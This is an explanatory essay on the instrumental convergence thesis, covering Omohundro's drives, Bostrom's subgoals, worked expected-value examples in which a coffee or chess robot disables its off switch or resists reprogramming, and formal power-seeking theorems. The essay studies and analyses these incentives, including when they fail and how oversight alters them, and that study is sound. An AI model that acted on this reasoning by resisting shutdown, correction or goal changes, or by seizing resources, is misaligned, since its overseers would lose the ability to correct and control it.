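# Instrumental convergence: what it claims, how to reason with it, and why it is hard to internalise

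## Goals, means and what the thesis says

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would often find the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and gaining resources. It matters most in the study of risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The developers of a powerful AI system may not know exactly what its goals are, but if most goals call for the same few means, they can still predict part of what it will do. For example, a system that must keep running to finish its work has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whether that work is designing weapons or sorting the post.

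### Final goals, instrumental goals and agents

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with something else. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to refuel. Suppose one driver is going to a wedding, another to a hospital bedside and another to the sea. None of them wants petrol for its own sake, but someone who wanted to meet them all without knowing their destinations would do well to wait at a filling station.

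The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people want to stay alive both for its own sake and for what they can do with the time, which makes human survival a confusing example. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that an artificial agent could place no final value on its own survival and still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, care about it as a means.

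"Agent" here means any system that chooses actions by what it expects them to bring about, or behaves as if it did, whatever its internal design. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) likewise includes any system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it is built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

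A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in text and produces more text. Developers make an agent of it by adding a task, some tools and a loop. The model receives the task (say, to find out why a program crashes and repair it) along with a description of the tools, such as a way to run commands or search the web. It writes a command, ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write the next command. After fifty rounds, the system has opened files, tried guesses, dropped the ones that failed and changed the program. By then, the easiest way to predict its next step is to ask what would help repair the program, and that is enough to make it an agent in the sense used here.

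The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a driver values arriving at 100 and not arriving at 0, and has a 90 percent chance of arriving after a stop for fuel but only a 50 percent chance without one. The stop raises the expected value of the trip from 50 to 90, even though the driver assigns no value to the fuel itself.

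### The claim

The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means would help with most of the things an agent might ultimately want, so a capable agent will probably pursue those means whatever its final goal is. Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording. He writes that some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

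That inference, from what is useful to what agents do, assumes that an agent can recognise what is useful. Bostrom therefore ties the prediction to intelligence, since a more intelligent agent is, other things equal, more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. His hedges ("wide range", "many", "likely") are part of the claim, and critics dispute how strong the claim is once they are included. He also notes that an observer may be able to foresee that an agent will seek resources without foreseeing how, because a very intelligent agent may find methods the observer has not thought of.

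An observer can recognise an agent's means without knowing its ends. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. He asks the reader to imagine landing on a distant planet and finding a huge structure of metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. The visitor cannot tell what the structure is for, since it might make cars, computers or something with no human counterpart. The visitor would still conclude that somebody built it on purpose, because many projects involve moving material from one place to another and moving energy without wasting it. Pipes of a hard, stable material do the first job and superconductors do the second. Diamonds and paperclips have almost nothing in common as products, but the best way to carry power to a diamond factory is probably close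 to the best way to carry it to a paperclip factory.

The inference from the machine to a builder is ordinary probabilistic reasoning. Builders with many different purposes would be likely to use superconducting cables, while geology would be very unlikely to produce them, so the cables are strong evidence of purpose but weak evidence about which purpose. When we use instrumental convergence to predict AI, we apply the same reasoning in the other direction. We start with an agent whose purpose we don't know and expect it to use superconducting cables, or whatever carries energy best.

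Yudkowsky also offers a rough definition, under which a strategy is convergent if, for at least 90 percent of possible utility functions, the best policy the agent can find follows that strategy. A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each situation, and a utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. The 90 percent threshold is a rough judgement, since there is no agreed way to count possible goals. The definition makes convergence a claim about a large majority of goals, given what we believe about the world, so a handful of exceptions does not refute it.

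An agent can arrive at a convergent strategy without explicit reasoning. Yudkowsky describes two ways a system might come to acquire more computing power, for example. It might understand that it is a program and that it achieves more of its goals on better hardware. Or its programmers might give it more computing power, it might then do better, and training might reinforce whatever behaviour had led to the extra power. The second system behaves much like the first, which is why the definition of an agent includes systems that only behave as if they chose actions for their consequences.

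### Minsky, Omohundro and Bostrom

An early version of the idea comes from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that Minsky imagined a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Although its goal is purely mathematical, the program might end up taking over all the Earth's resources, as a program designed for conquest would, to build more powerful supercomputers for the job.

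The Riemann Hypothesis is no longer open. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, Lean users had confirmed that both the statement and the proof were correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein reports that his own four machine checks finished without errors.

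An AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without destroying the Earth, but this is not evidence against Minsky's story, which concerns an agent with a single goal, no other limits on what it may do and the means to seize what it lacks. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge, a mathematician, guided the work over a period of months. According to Alpöge's own statement, Claude took the lead near the end. But even a proof found by Claude alone would have tested Minsky's story only if Claude had also had the agent's freedom and single-mindedness.

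The proof does not confirm the story either. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky calling the hypothesis the challenge that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. His remark is about how capable AI has become, whereas Minsky's point was about what a capable machine would have reason to do. The proof does undermine one detail of the story, the assumption that existing computers would not be enough. Anyone who wants to keep the story can replace the hypothesis with a task that never ends, such as Bostrom's example of calculating the decimals of pi.

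Omohundro turned the anecdote into a general argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his talk on the paper, he argued that unless its designers are very careful, a powerful enough chess robot will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources so that it can play more chess.

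Omohundro argues that a system that can rewrite its own software has a reason to find and remove faults in its own decision-making. One such fault is a circular preference. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy on every leg, and never end up better off by their own standards. Omohundro holds that a system with no such faults behaves as though it were maximising expected value, and that self-improving systems will tend towards this behaviour.

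Bostrom calls Omohundro's two papers pioneering and regards the underlying idea as the same, but his claim is weaker. He doubts that agents have any strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit its incoherent beliefs may lose little by keeping them, and it saves the effort of fixing them. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He observes that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

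The two lists of subgoals overlap heavily:

| In plain words | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| Keeping one's final goals | Protecting the utility function from modification, and the system that measures utility from corruption | Goal-content integrity |
| Getting better at deciding | Modelling and improving oneself, clarifying one's goals, approximating rational economic behaviour | Cognitive enhancement |
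| Doing more with what one has | Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection |
| Having more to use | Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition |

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the thesis and his five categories to a much wider audience. Shorter lists, such as the one in the EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis*, include only self-preservation, goal preservation and resource acquisition. The exact number matters little because the categories overlap. Better technology is hard to distinguish from more efficient use of resources, and a copy that pursues an agent's goals may serve the agent as well as its own survival would.

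### Could a very intelligent agent have a trivial goal?

Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, a separate claim that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a brilliant agent could care about nothing but counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions (a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long), and he does not claim that engineers would find every combination easy to build. Olle Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) treats orthogonality as one of two cornerstones of the theory and examines the theory from four directions, including moral realism,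 the view that there are objective moral facts. Orthogonality would be threatened if every sufficiently intelligent agent grasped such facts and had to act on them. Bostrom replies that an agent might be excellent at choosing means and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. Convergence could hold even if orthogonality were false. If all very intelligent agents ended up with one benevolent final goal, they might still need energy and time to pursue it, but convergence would be much less interesting because anyone could predict their behaviour from the goal directly. Shared means are worth knowing about when final goals could vary widely, as orthogonality implies.

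### Deriving, limiting and applying the idea

The list in the table takes a minute to learn, but someone who can repeat it may still be unable to use it. Internalising the idea means being able to derive it, recognise its limits and apply it without prompting.

Deriving subgoals means starting from an unfamiliar goal and working out what would help achieve it. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a superintelligence that wants only to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Someone who can derive its subgoals starts with the button, rather than with the claim that the superintelligence will seek self-preservation. They ask what might release the button next week or in a thousand years, and find that preventing this would take guards, spare parts and a supply of energy.

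Limiting the thesis means being able to say where its reasoning stops applying. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more knowledge of its own. An agent that arrives after its rivals have claimed everything within reach may have no chance to expand. In the LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky gives the example of somebody who treasures a particular oak tree. Most of the goals this person might have had would favour cutting it down for timber, but the person does not have those goals and leaves the tree standing.

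Applying the idea is harder to practise, because real cases don't look like the familiar examples. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to keep its warehouse records accurate, and the agent requests access to the purchasing system. Someone who can apply the idea would ask whether the goal of accurate records gives the agent a reason to want that access, whether it would want the same access if it had a different task, and whether a line in its instructions explains the request just as well.

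## How to derive the shared subgoals from a goal

We can derive the subgoals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists with pencil and paper. We first choose a final goal and write down what could stop the agent from achieving it. We then list the actions open to the agent, including doing nothing, and calculate the expected value of each. Finally, we repeat the calculation with a very different goal. An action that has the highest expected value under both goals is a candidate for a convergent subgoal, and it becomes a stronger candidate with each further goal under which it ranks first.

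### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises the argument for self-preservation as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In Scientific American he describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its off switch because it can't deliver coffee while it is off. Russell says this reason is neither innate nor something people put there.

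Suppose the robot values a delivered coffee at 1 and everything else at 0. There is a 20 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it delivers the coffee 80 percent of the time, for an expected value of 0.8. If it disables the switch first, it is certain to deliver, but it counts the time and effort as a loss of 0.05, which leaves 0.95. A robot that picks the option with the higher expected value will disable the switch.

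That comparison used no facts about coffee, so it applies to any goal, since every goal gives success some value V. If p is the chance of shutdown and c is the value the agent gives up to prevent it, leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − p)V and disabling it is worth V − c. The agent therefore has a reason to disable the switch whenever pV > c, meaning that the expected loss from shutdown is greater than what the agent gives up to prevent it.

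The same reasoning applies to a different goal, that of Omohundro's chess robot, which wants only to win as many games as it can. Suppose it expects to win 100 games this year, but there is a 20 percent chance that its owners will unplug it halfway through, and stopping them would use up time in which it could have won 5 games. If it does nothing, it can expect 90 wins (an 80 percent chance of 100 and a 20 percent chance of 50). If it stops them, it can expect 95. Although this shutdown would destroy only half of what the robot wants, preventing it is still the better choice. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that if the owners seem likely to keep trying, the robot has a reason to kill them, because nothing in a utility function about chess counts against murder.

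These calculations assume, among other things, that the agent understands it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The Alignment Forum's entry on Russell's line calls this having enough "big-picture awareness". A robot whose model of the world contains no off switch would in effect set p to zero and leave the switch alone.

The robot also treats the person at the switch as an obstacle, much like a power cut. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that can either carry out a plan at once or announce it and wait, giving a person the chance to switch it off. Suppose the person lets the robot go ahead with probability q, whether or not the plan is good. A plan worth U is then worth qU to a robot that waits, so a robot that expects U to be positive never gains by waiting. With q = 0.8 and U = 1, these are the coffee robot's numbers, leaving out what it loses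 by disabling the switch. Waiting can become the better choice if the robot is unsure what the person wants and the person's decision is evidence about it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base a proposed remedy on that.

Finally, achieving the goal has to depend on this particular robot. If a second robot will fetch the coffee whenever the first one is off, the first has no reason to prevent its own shutdown. The same goes for software that can copy itself. For such agents, Bostrom regards goal preservation as in a sense more fundamental than survival. Surviving copies don't help achieve the original goal if they have all stopped pursuing it.

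### Keeping the same goal

Suppose the chess robot's owners plan to reprogram it to care about draughts as well (an example of Omohundro's), so that next year it would win 50 games of chess and 50 of draughts instead of 100 games of chess. The reprogrammed robot would count all 100 wins as successes, but the robot deciding today whether to cooperate counts only chess. It compares 100 wins with 50, so it has a reason to resist as long as resisting means giving up fewer than 50 chess wins. A coffee robot whose owners want it to split its time between coffee and tea would reason the same way. Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals, because a sensible agent revises its subgoals whenever it learns something new.

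Everything here depends on which goal does the scoring. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work this out for a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text and finds a bug in the interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score. What it does next depends on its design:

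- An agent that scores each future by the goal it will have at that time types the command, since every future then looks perfect.
- An agent that does not foresee how changing itself would change its later moves is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident.
- An agent that foresees the effects and scores them by its present goal leaves its utility function alone, because its altered successor would have no reason to win at chess.

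Goal preservation therefore takes more than intelligence. The agent must foresee what a change would do and judge the result by its current goal. Even then, the proof covers only changes to the utility function. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the third agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. The agent would also resist its designers if they had given it the wrong goal and wanted to correct it.

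Sometimes an agent serves its present goal best by changing it. If the robot will be scrapped unless it learns draughts, it should accept the new program, because 50 games of chess are better than none. Bostrom describes an agent that misses good deals because nobody trusts it. To get those deals, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others inspect the change. Some philosophers also question whether an agent makes any mistake when it drops a goal.

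### Gaining resources

More computing power would let the chess robot look further ahead, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. The general argument does not depend on these details. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) points out that extra resources can only add to what an agent can do, since it can always leave them unused. The best plan with the resources is therefore at least as good as the best plan without them. It is strictly better if it includes a step the agent could not otherwise take. But a coffee robot whose battery already lasts the whole trip gains nothing from a second battery.

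Benson-Tilsen and Soares model this with a universe of separate regions, where the agent may care about some regions and not others. Suppose it cares what happens in a city and is indifferent to a desert. If it can build solar panels in the desert that eventually produce at least as much energy as it spent on them, adding the panels to its plan never makes the plan worse, and any extra energy may make the city better by the agent's standards. Because it is indifferent to the desert, it has no reason to protect the desert from being used this way. Bostrom similarly describes a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet but could still use material from elsewhere to calculate better plans for that planet, or to build defences around it.

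The argument assumes that gathering the resources uses up less than it yields, and that the agent doesn't care what happens to the place they come from. Either assumption can be false. The resources might be in a desert inside a nature reserve that the agent values, or gathering them might always use up more than it yields.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more abstract version, which compares the sets of options that different positions leave open. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other's options in every direction, as having more money or energy might, practically every agent with any preferences will choose it and will accept at least a small loss or risk to get it. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to survival. A destroyed agent has a single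 option left, while a surviving agent could get roughly the same outcome by doing nothing and keeps all its other options.

The word "roughly" is needed because an agent's mere existence might provoke somebody, and then sitting still would not have the same result as being gone. Tarsney also concedes that it takes a good deal of idealisation to suppose that any resource helps with every possible end. In real choices, one set of options seldom contains the other, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. If the chess robot spends its money on a faster computer, it can no longer spend it on a tutor. An observer can't predict which it will buy from the argument about shared means alone, and needs to know something about chess.

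### Reasoning better

Suppose the coffee robot has time to visit only one of two cafés. Exactly one is open, and the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is the nearer one. If it goes straight to the nearer café, its expected value is 0.6. Telephoning first subtracts 0.05 but ensures that it chooses correctly, so its expected value rises to 0.95. The chess robot benefits in the same way from finding out which openings its next opponent plays badly.

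Free information cannot make an agent worse off in this kind of calculation, because the agent could ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Tarsney treats improvements in thinking the same way when they let an agent draw more from evidence it already has. Information helps only if it could change the decision. If the robot already knew that both cafés were open, the call would waste 0.05. As Bostrom notes, the reasoning also assumes that the agent does not value ignorance and that other agents cannot see what it knows.

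An agent usually spends time or other resources once to improve its reasoning, then benefits for as long as it keeps working. Suppose the chess robot wins half its games, and rewriting its search algorithm would raise that to 55 percent but take up the time of 20 games. If it has time for 1,000 more games, it would win 500 on average without the rewrite and 539 with it. If it has time for only 100, it would win 50 on average without the rewrite and 44 with it. Other things being equal, then, improvement is worth more early in a long project and may not be worthwhile near the end.

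An agent can even have a reason to become less intelligent. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. It no longer has to find its way anywhere, and a brain uses a lot of energy.

### Making the result fail

You can find out what a derivation depends on by changing its assumptions and seeing when the conclusion no longer follows. The table lists changes to the coffee robot's circumstances, made one at a time.

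| Circumstances | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.80 | 0.95 | Disable |
| The coffee arrives before anyone can reach the switch | 1.00 | 0.95 | Leave |
| Disabling costs 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Leave |
| The robot also counts disobedience as a loss of 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | Leave |
| The robot's only goal is to be off | 0.20 | −0.05 | Leave |

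The second row shows why the length of the task matters. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues for self-preservation on the grounds that the system is still working in nearly all the futures in which it achieves its goal. That is also true of the robot on its short errand, but it gains nothing by touching the switch. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, observe that survival helps the coffee robot only for as long as fetching a coffee takes, and they worry more about goals of much wider scope. If there is a 1 percent chance of shutdown each day, a robot with a one-day task faces a 1 percent risk and should not give up 0.05 to remove it. A robot whose project takes a year and is worth nothing until complete has about a 97 percent chance of being shut down before it finishes, so it should give up almost anything to remove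 that risk.

In the third row, the robot leaves the switch alone once disabling it would subtract more than 0.2, the value the robot stood to lose by doing nothing. The subtraction need not come from time or effort. A 30 percent chance that somebody would notice the robot working on the switch and immediately unplug it would reduce the value of disabling to 0.65, even with the original deduction unchanged. People can therefore remove the incentive in a particular case without changing the robot's goals, by making the switch hard to reach or the attempt easy to detect, though a more capable robot might then find an easier or less detectable method.

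In the fourth row, the robot has a second final goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that a means to one goal may not serve its goals as a whole. To predict what such an agent will do, we need to know how much weight it gives each goal. Here the robot leaves the switch alone as long as it counts disobedience as a loss of more than 0.15. But if the coffee is for a head of state and the robot values it at 10, leaving the switch alone is worth 8 and disabling it is worth 9.45, so the robot disables the switch even though it gives instructions the same weight as before.

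If the robot's goal is to be off, even leaving the switch alone is a poor choice, because it could press the switch itself and get very nearly 1. Elliott Thornley's model of shutdown, which Thorstad examines, lets the agent leave the button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it. The agent will press it if it expects to do better by its own goals after a shutdown. Ordinary goals can also favour shutdown. A coffee robot would have an instrumental reason to turn itself off if it discovered that its battery was about to set fire to the café, and so to the coffee. Researchers have tried to settle how many goals favour staying on and how many favour shutdown with theorems about small models.

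### Useful is not the same as best

The original calculation showed that disabling the switch is better than doing nothing about it, but not that an agent will disable it. To claim that agents will do X, we have to compare X with the best plan that leaves X out. In the LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky imagines somebody who wants to get to San Francisco and could pay him $20,000 for a plane ticket. Buying it is better than staying at home, but somebody else is selling a ticket for $400, and a traveller with any other use for the remaining $19,600 will buy that one.

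The coffee robot also has an option like the $400 ticket. It can tell the person standing by the switch that it will be back in two minutes. This lowers the expected value by 0.01 but reduces the chance of a shutdown from 20 percent to 2 percent, so the option is worth 0.97, and the robot has no reason to touch the switch. Anyone who listed only the first two options would have wrongly predicted sabotage. Many derivations go wrong at this step of listing the available actions, because there may always be another action that nobody has thought of. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, emphasizes a related gap between what would help an agent's goal and what the agent would actually pursue.

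The same mistake can make AI look safer than it is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss Mark Waser's argument that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are also convergent subgoals. Trade does help with most goals, but in their model agents trade only while it brings in more than they could get by force or other means. Trade may well be the best option for a weak agent, but it may stop being the best if the agent becomes strong enough to take what it wants at little risk.

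### Broad and narrow subgoals

"Have more resources" is a much safer prediction than "mine with pickaxes", another of Yudkowsky's examples. The pickaxe prediction fails if there is a better tool, such as a drill, but the resource prediction fails only if some plan that uses no extra resources beats every plan that does, including the plans with drills. It is hard to imagine such a plan for a goal like making as many paperclips as possible.

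The best plan in a broad category is at least as good as the best plan in any part of it, so the broad category is more likely to contain the best plan overall. It is also more likely to contain the best plan for a different goal. A robot that mines iron for paperclips needs ore and a robot that plays chess needs processors, but both are gathering resources. Similarly, once the coffee robot had a better option than disabling its off switch, which was to make a polite remark, the prediction "disable the off switch" failed. The prediction "reduce the chance of a shutdown before the coffee arrives" covered both options.

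The more broadly a subgoal is described, the less specific the prediction becomes. A security engineer who knows only that a system has a reason to avoid shutdown does not know whether to expect a disabled switch, a hidden copy or a persuasive email. At the extreme, "do whatever works best" is true of every capable agent and rules out nothing. A useful subgoal has to be broad enough to still apply when the goal changes, and narrow enough that some behaviour would count as evidence against it.

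Narrow plans still help us estimate how much an agent will achieve. If we can see how an unopposed paperclip maximiser could make a billion paperclips with pickaxes, we should expect a highly capable one to make at least a billion, whatever tools it uses. LessWrong's entry applies this to property rights. Anyone who predicts that such a machine would respect them has to show how it could make more paperclips that way than by the most effective plan we can think of that ignores them.

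## A small mathematical model of which goals favour staying on

The coffee robot has a reason to prevent its shutdown, while a robot whose only goal is to be off has a reason to cause it. To find out which is more typical, we need a way to count goals, which is easiest in a world so small that we can list them all.

### Counting by hand

Suppose an agent can either shut down and stay off for ever, or walk to a junction and from there enter room A, B or C, where it will stay for ever. The agent is patient, so it cares only about the state it ends up in. Its goal is then a ranking of the four final states from best to worst.

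There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such rankings. Being off comes first in 6 of them, because the three rooms can follow in any of 6 orders. One of the rooms comes first in the other 18, so three quarters of the possible goals favour staying on, although an agent with one of these goals wants to stay on only as a way of reaching a room.

We can get the same 3 to 1 ratio without listing the rankings. If a ranking starts with off, such as off, A, B, C, swapping off with A, B or C gives a ranking that starts with A, B or C respectively. Each of the 6 rankings that favour shutdown yields 3 that favour staying on, and these swaps never produce the same ranking twice.

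Shutdown comes first in as many rankings as any other state. Room A, for example, also comes first in only 6, so 18 goals favour ending up somewhere else. Most goals favour staying on because the first choice is between the off state alone and three rooms. If one door led to both the off state and room A, and another led to rooms B and C, 12 goals would favour each door.

### States, discounting and power

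*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves general versions of this result for Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it). Such a process has a finite number of states and actions, and the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A reward function R gives every state a number, and these numbers replace the ranking.

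The model also has a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how patient the agent is. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t times its full value. An optimal policy collects the highest total discounted reward, and Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

Even in the small world, whether the agent stays on can depend on its patience. Suppose being off gives a reward of 1 at every step, the junction gives 0 and the best room gives 1.2. With γ = 0.9, shutting down is worth 9 and going to the room is worth 9.72, so the agent stays on. With γ = 0.5, shutting down is worth 1 and going to the room is worth 0.6, so the agent shuts down because the room's higher reward doesn't make up for the one-step delay.

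Power, in this model, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure it by asking how well an agent could do from a given state s, on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the discounted total reward the agent collects from s by following the best policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent cannot control it. E is the average over the reward functions that an observer considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The fraction in front turns the total over all future steps into an average per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

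In the small world, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that is off receives that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so the power of being off is 1/2. An agent at the junction can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such rewards is 3/4 on average, so the junction has a power of 3/4.

The result depends on which reward functions we average over. If we include only the function that gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state has the most power. The formula also assumes that the agent will find the best policy, however hard it is to find. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery.

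The action that leads to more power is also not always the better one. In an appendix, they build a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With rewards drawn at random as before, the action that leads to less power is optimal with probability 2/3. The more powerful state offers everything the other does and one thing more, but for most goals, going through it takes longer.

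### The theorems, and what "most" means

The theorems compare sets of options. An option here is a record of how often a policy would visit each state, with later visits discounted. F(s) is the set of the agent's options at s. It contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in F(s′) into an option in F(s). For the patient agent only the lasting states matter, so its options are {off} if it is switched off and {A, B, C} if it stays on. Swapping off with A turns {off} into {A}, which is part of {A, B, C}, so the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one.

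"Most" has an exact meaning too. Rearranging a reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way gives a family of reward functions called an orbit. The statement X ≥most Y means that, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make X greater than Y as make Y greater than X. The small world has six states, counting the starting point and the junction, so a reward function with six different numbers has 720 rearrangements. Of these, 540 would lead a patient agent to stay on and 180 would lead it to shut down.

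This is weaker than the everyday word because it ignores ties and an even split would satisfy it. It is also stronger, because it has to hold in every orbit, so starting with unusual numbers doesn't avoid it. It also counts every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues note that people might be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others, and Thorstad's criticism depends on this point.

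Their results about options, in words and symbols, are these:

- States with more options tend to have more power. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).
- Actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. Let P(a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal. If a and a′ lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, and the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′, then P(a, γ) ≥most P(a′, γ).

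Both hold at every discount rate, but they need copies that match step by step, which few environments have. Even the small world lacks them, because walking to a room takes one step longer than shutting down. A one-step countdown before shutdown would repair the match. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another version for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. It compares the lasting patterns that an agent can settle into and ignores how the agent gets there. If a set of patterns D contains a copy of another set D′, and the agent's remaining patterns share no states with either, then P(D) ≥most P(D′).

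Such an agent therefore tends not to stay for ever in any particular state if it has others to choose from. A robot in a room will tend not to idle permanently at the centre, though it may well pass through. It can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, a game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, but let the reward function vary. Walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible patterns, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including a great many unrelated to the game's score.

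They also suggest that real agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if physically able, and they conjecture that very patient ones would gather resources at others' expense. Neither statement is a theorem about real AI. They acknowledge that most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent and that trained systems are rarely optimal.

### Agents that are not optimal

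Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the swapping argument does not require agents to be optimal. They consider any decision-making procedure with adjustable settings, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead to the first set, we can rearrange them so that they lead to the second. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. The three swaps in the small world give the ratio of 3 to 1.

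The condition is easy to meet. It covers a Pac-Man that maximises its utility, one that picks its final outcome at random, and one that dies if a dial reads 1 and survives if it reads anything from 2 to 6. It excludes a Pac-Man that dies whatever its settings. The result is therefore hard to avoid, but it has little to do with wanting anything, since the Pac-Man controlled by the dial meets the condition without having goals.

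Whether a trained system meets the condition depends on its ability. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which an older learning algorithm, DQN, never leaves the first room. No choice of rewards will make it leave, so it isn't retargetable. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, which contain a sword, while the first room holds only a key. An agent trained this way stays in the first room only if the key is worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people value algorithms they can direct at many different tasks.

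In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only goals that fit an agent's training, meaning goals for which its behaviour in training was the best possible. More than one goal can fit. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was at the end of every training level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

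Suppose such an agent reaches a new situation where it could shut down and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Its training placed no limits on how it values the new states, so swapping their values gives goals that fit the training just as well. If the agent is patient enough and can reach n states that it could keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals with a preference favour avoiding shutdown. This is 3/4 with three such states, as before, and 99 percent with 99.

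The proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that training picked this goal at random from those that fit, and that no reward is negative. The last assumption matters because, in this version of the model, being off gives a reward only once, while other states give one on every visit. If all the rewards were negative, a single negative reward for shutting down could easily be the best option. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that Krakovna and Kramar have replaced one idealisation with another, since they no longer assume an optimal agent in general but do assume a goal that fits its training.

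### Replacing shutdown with nine states

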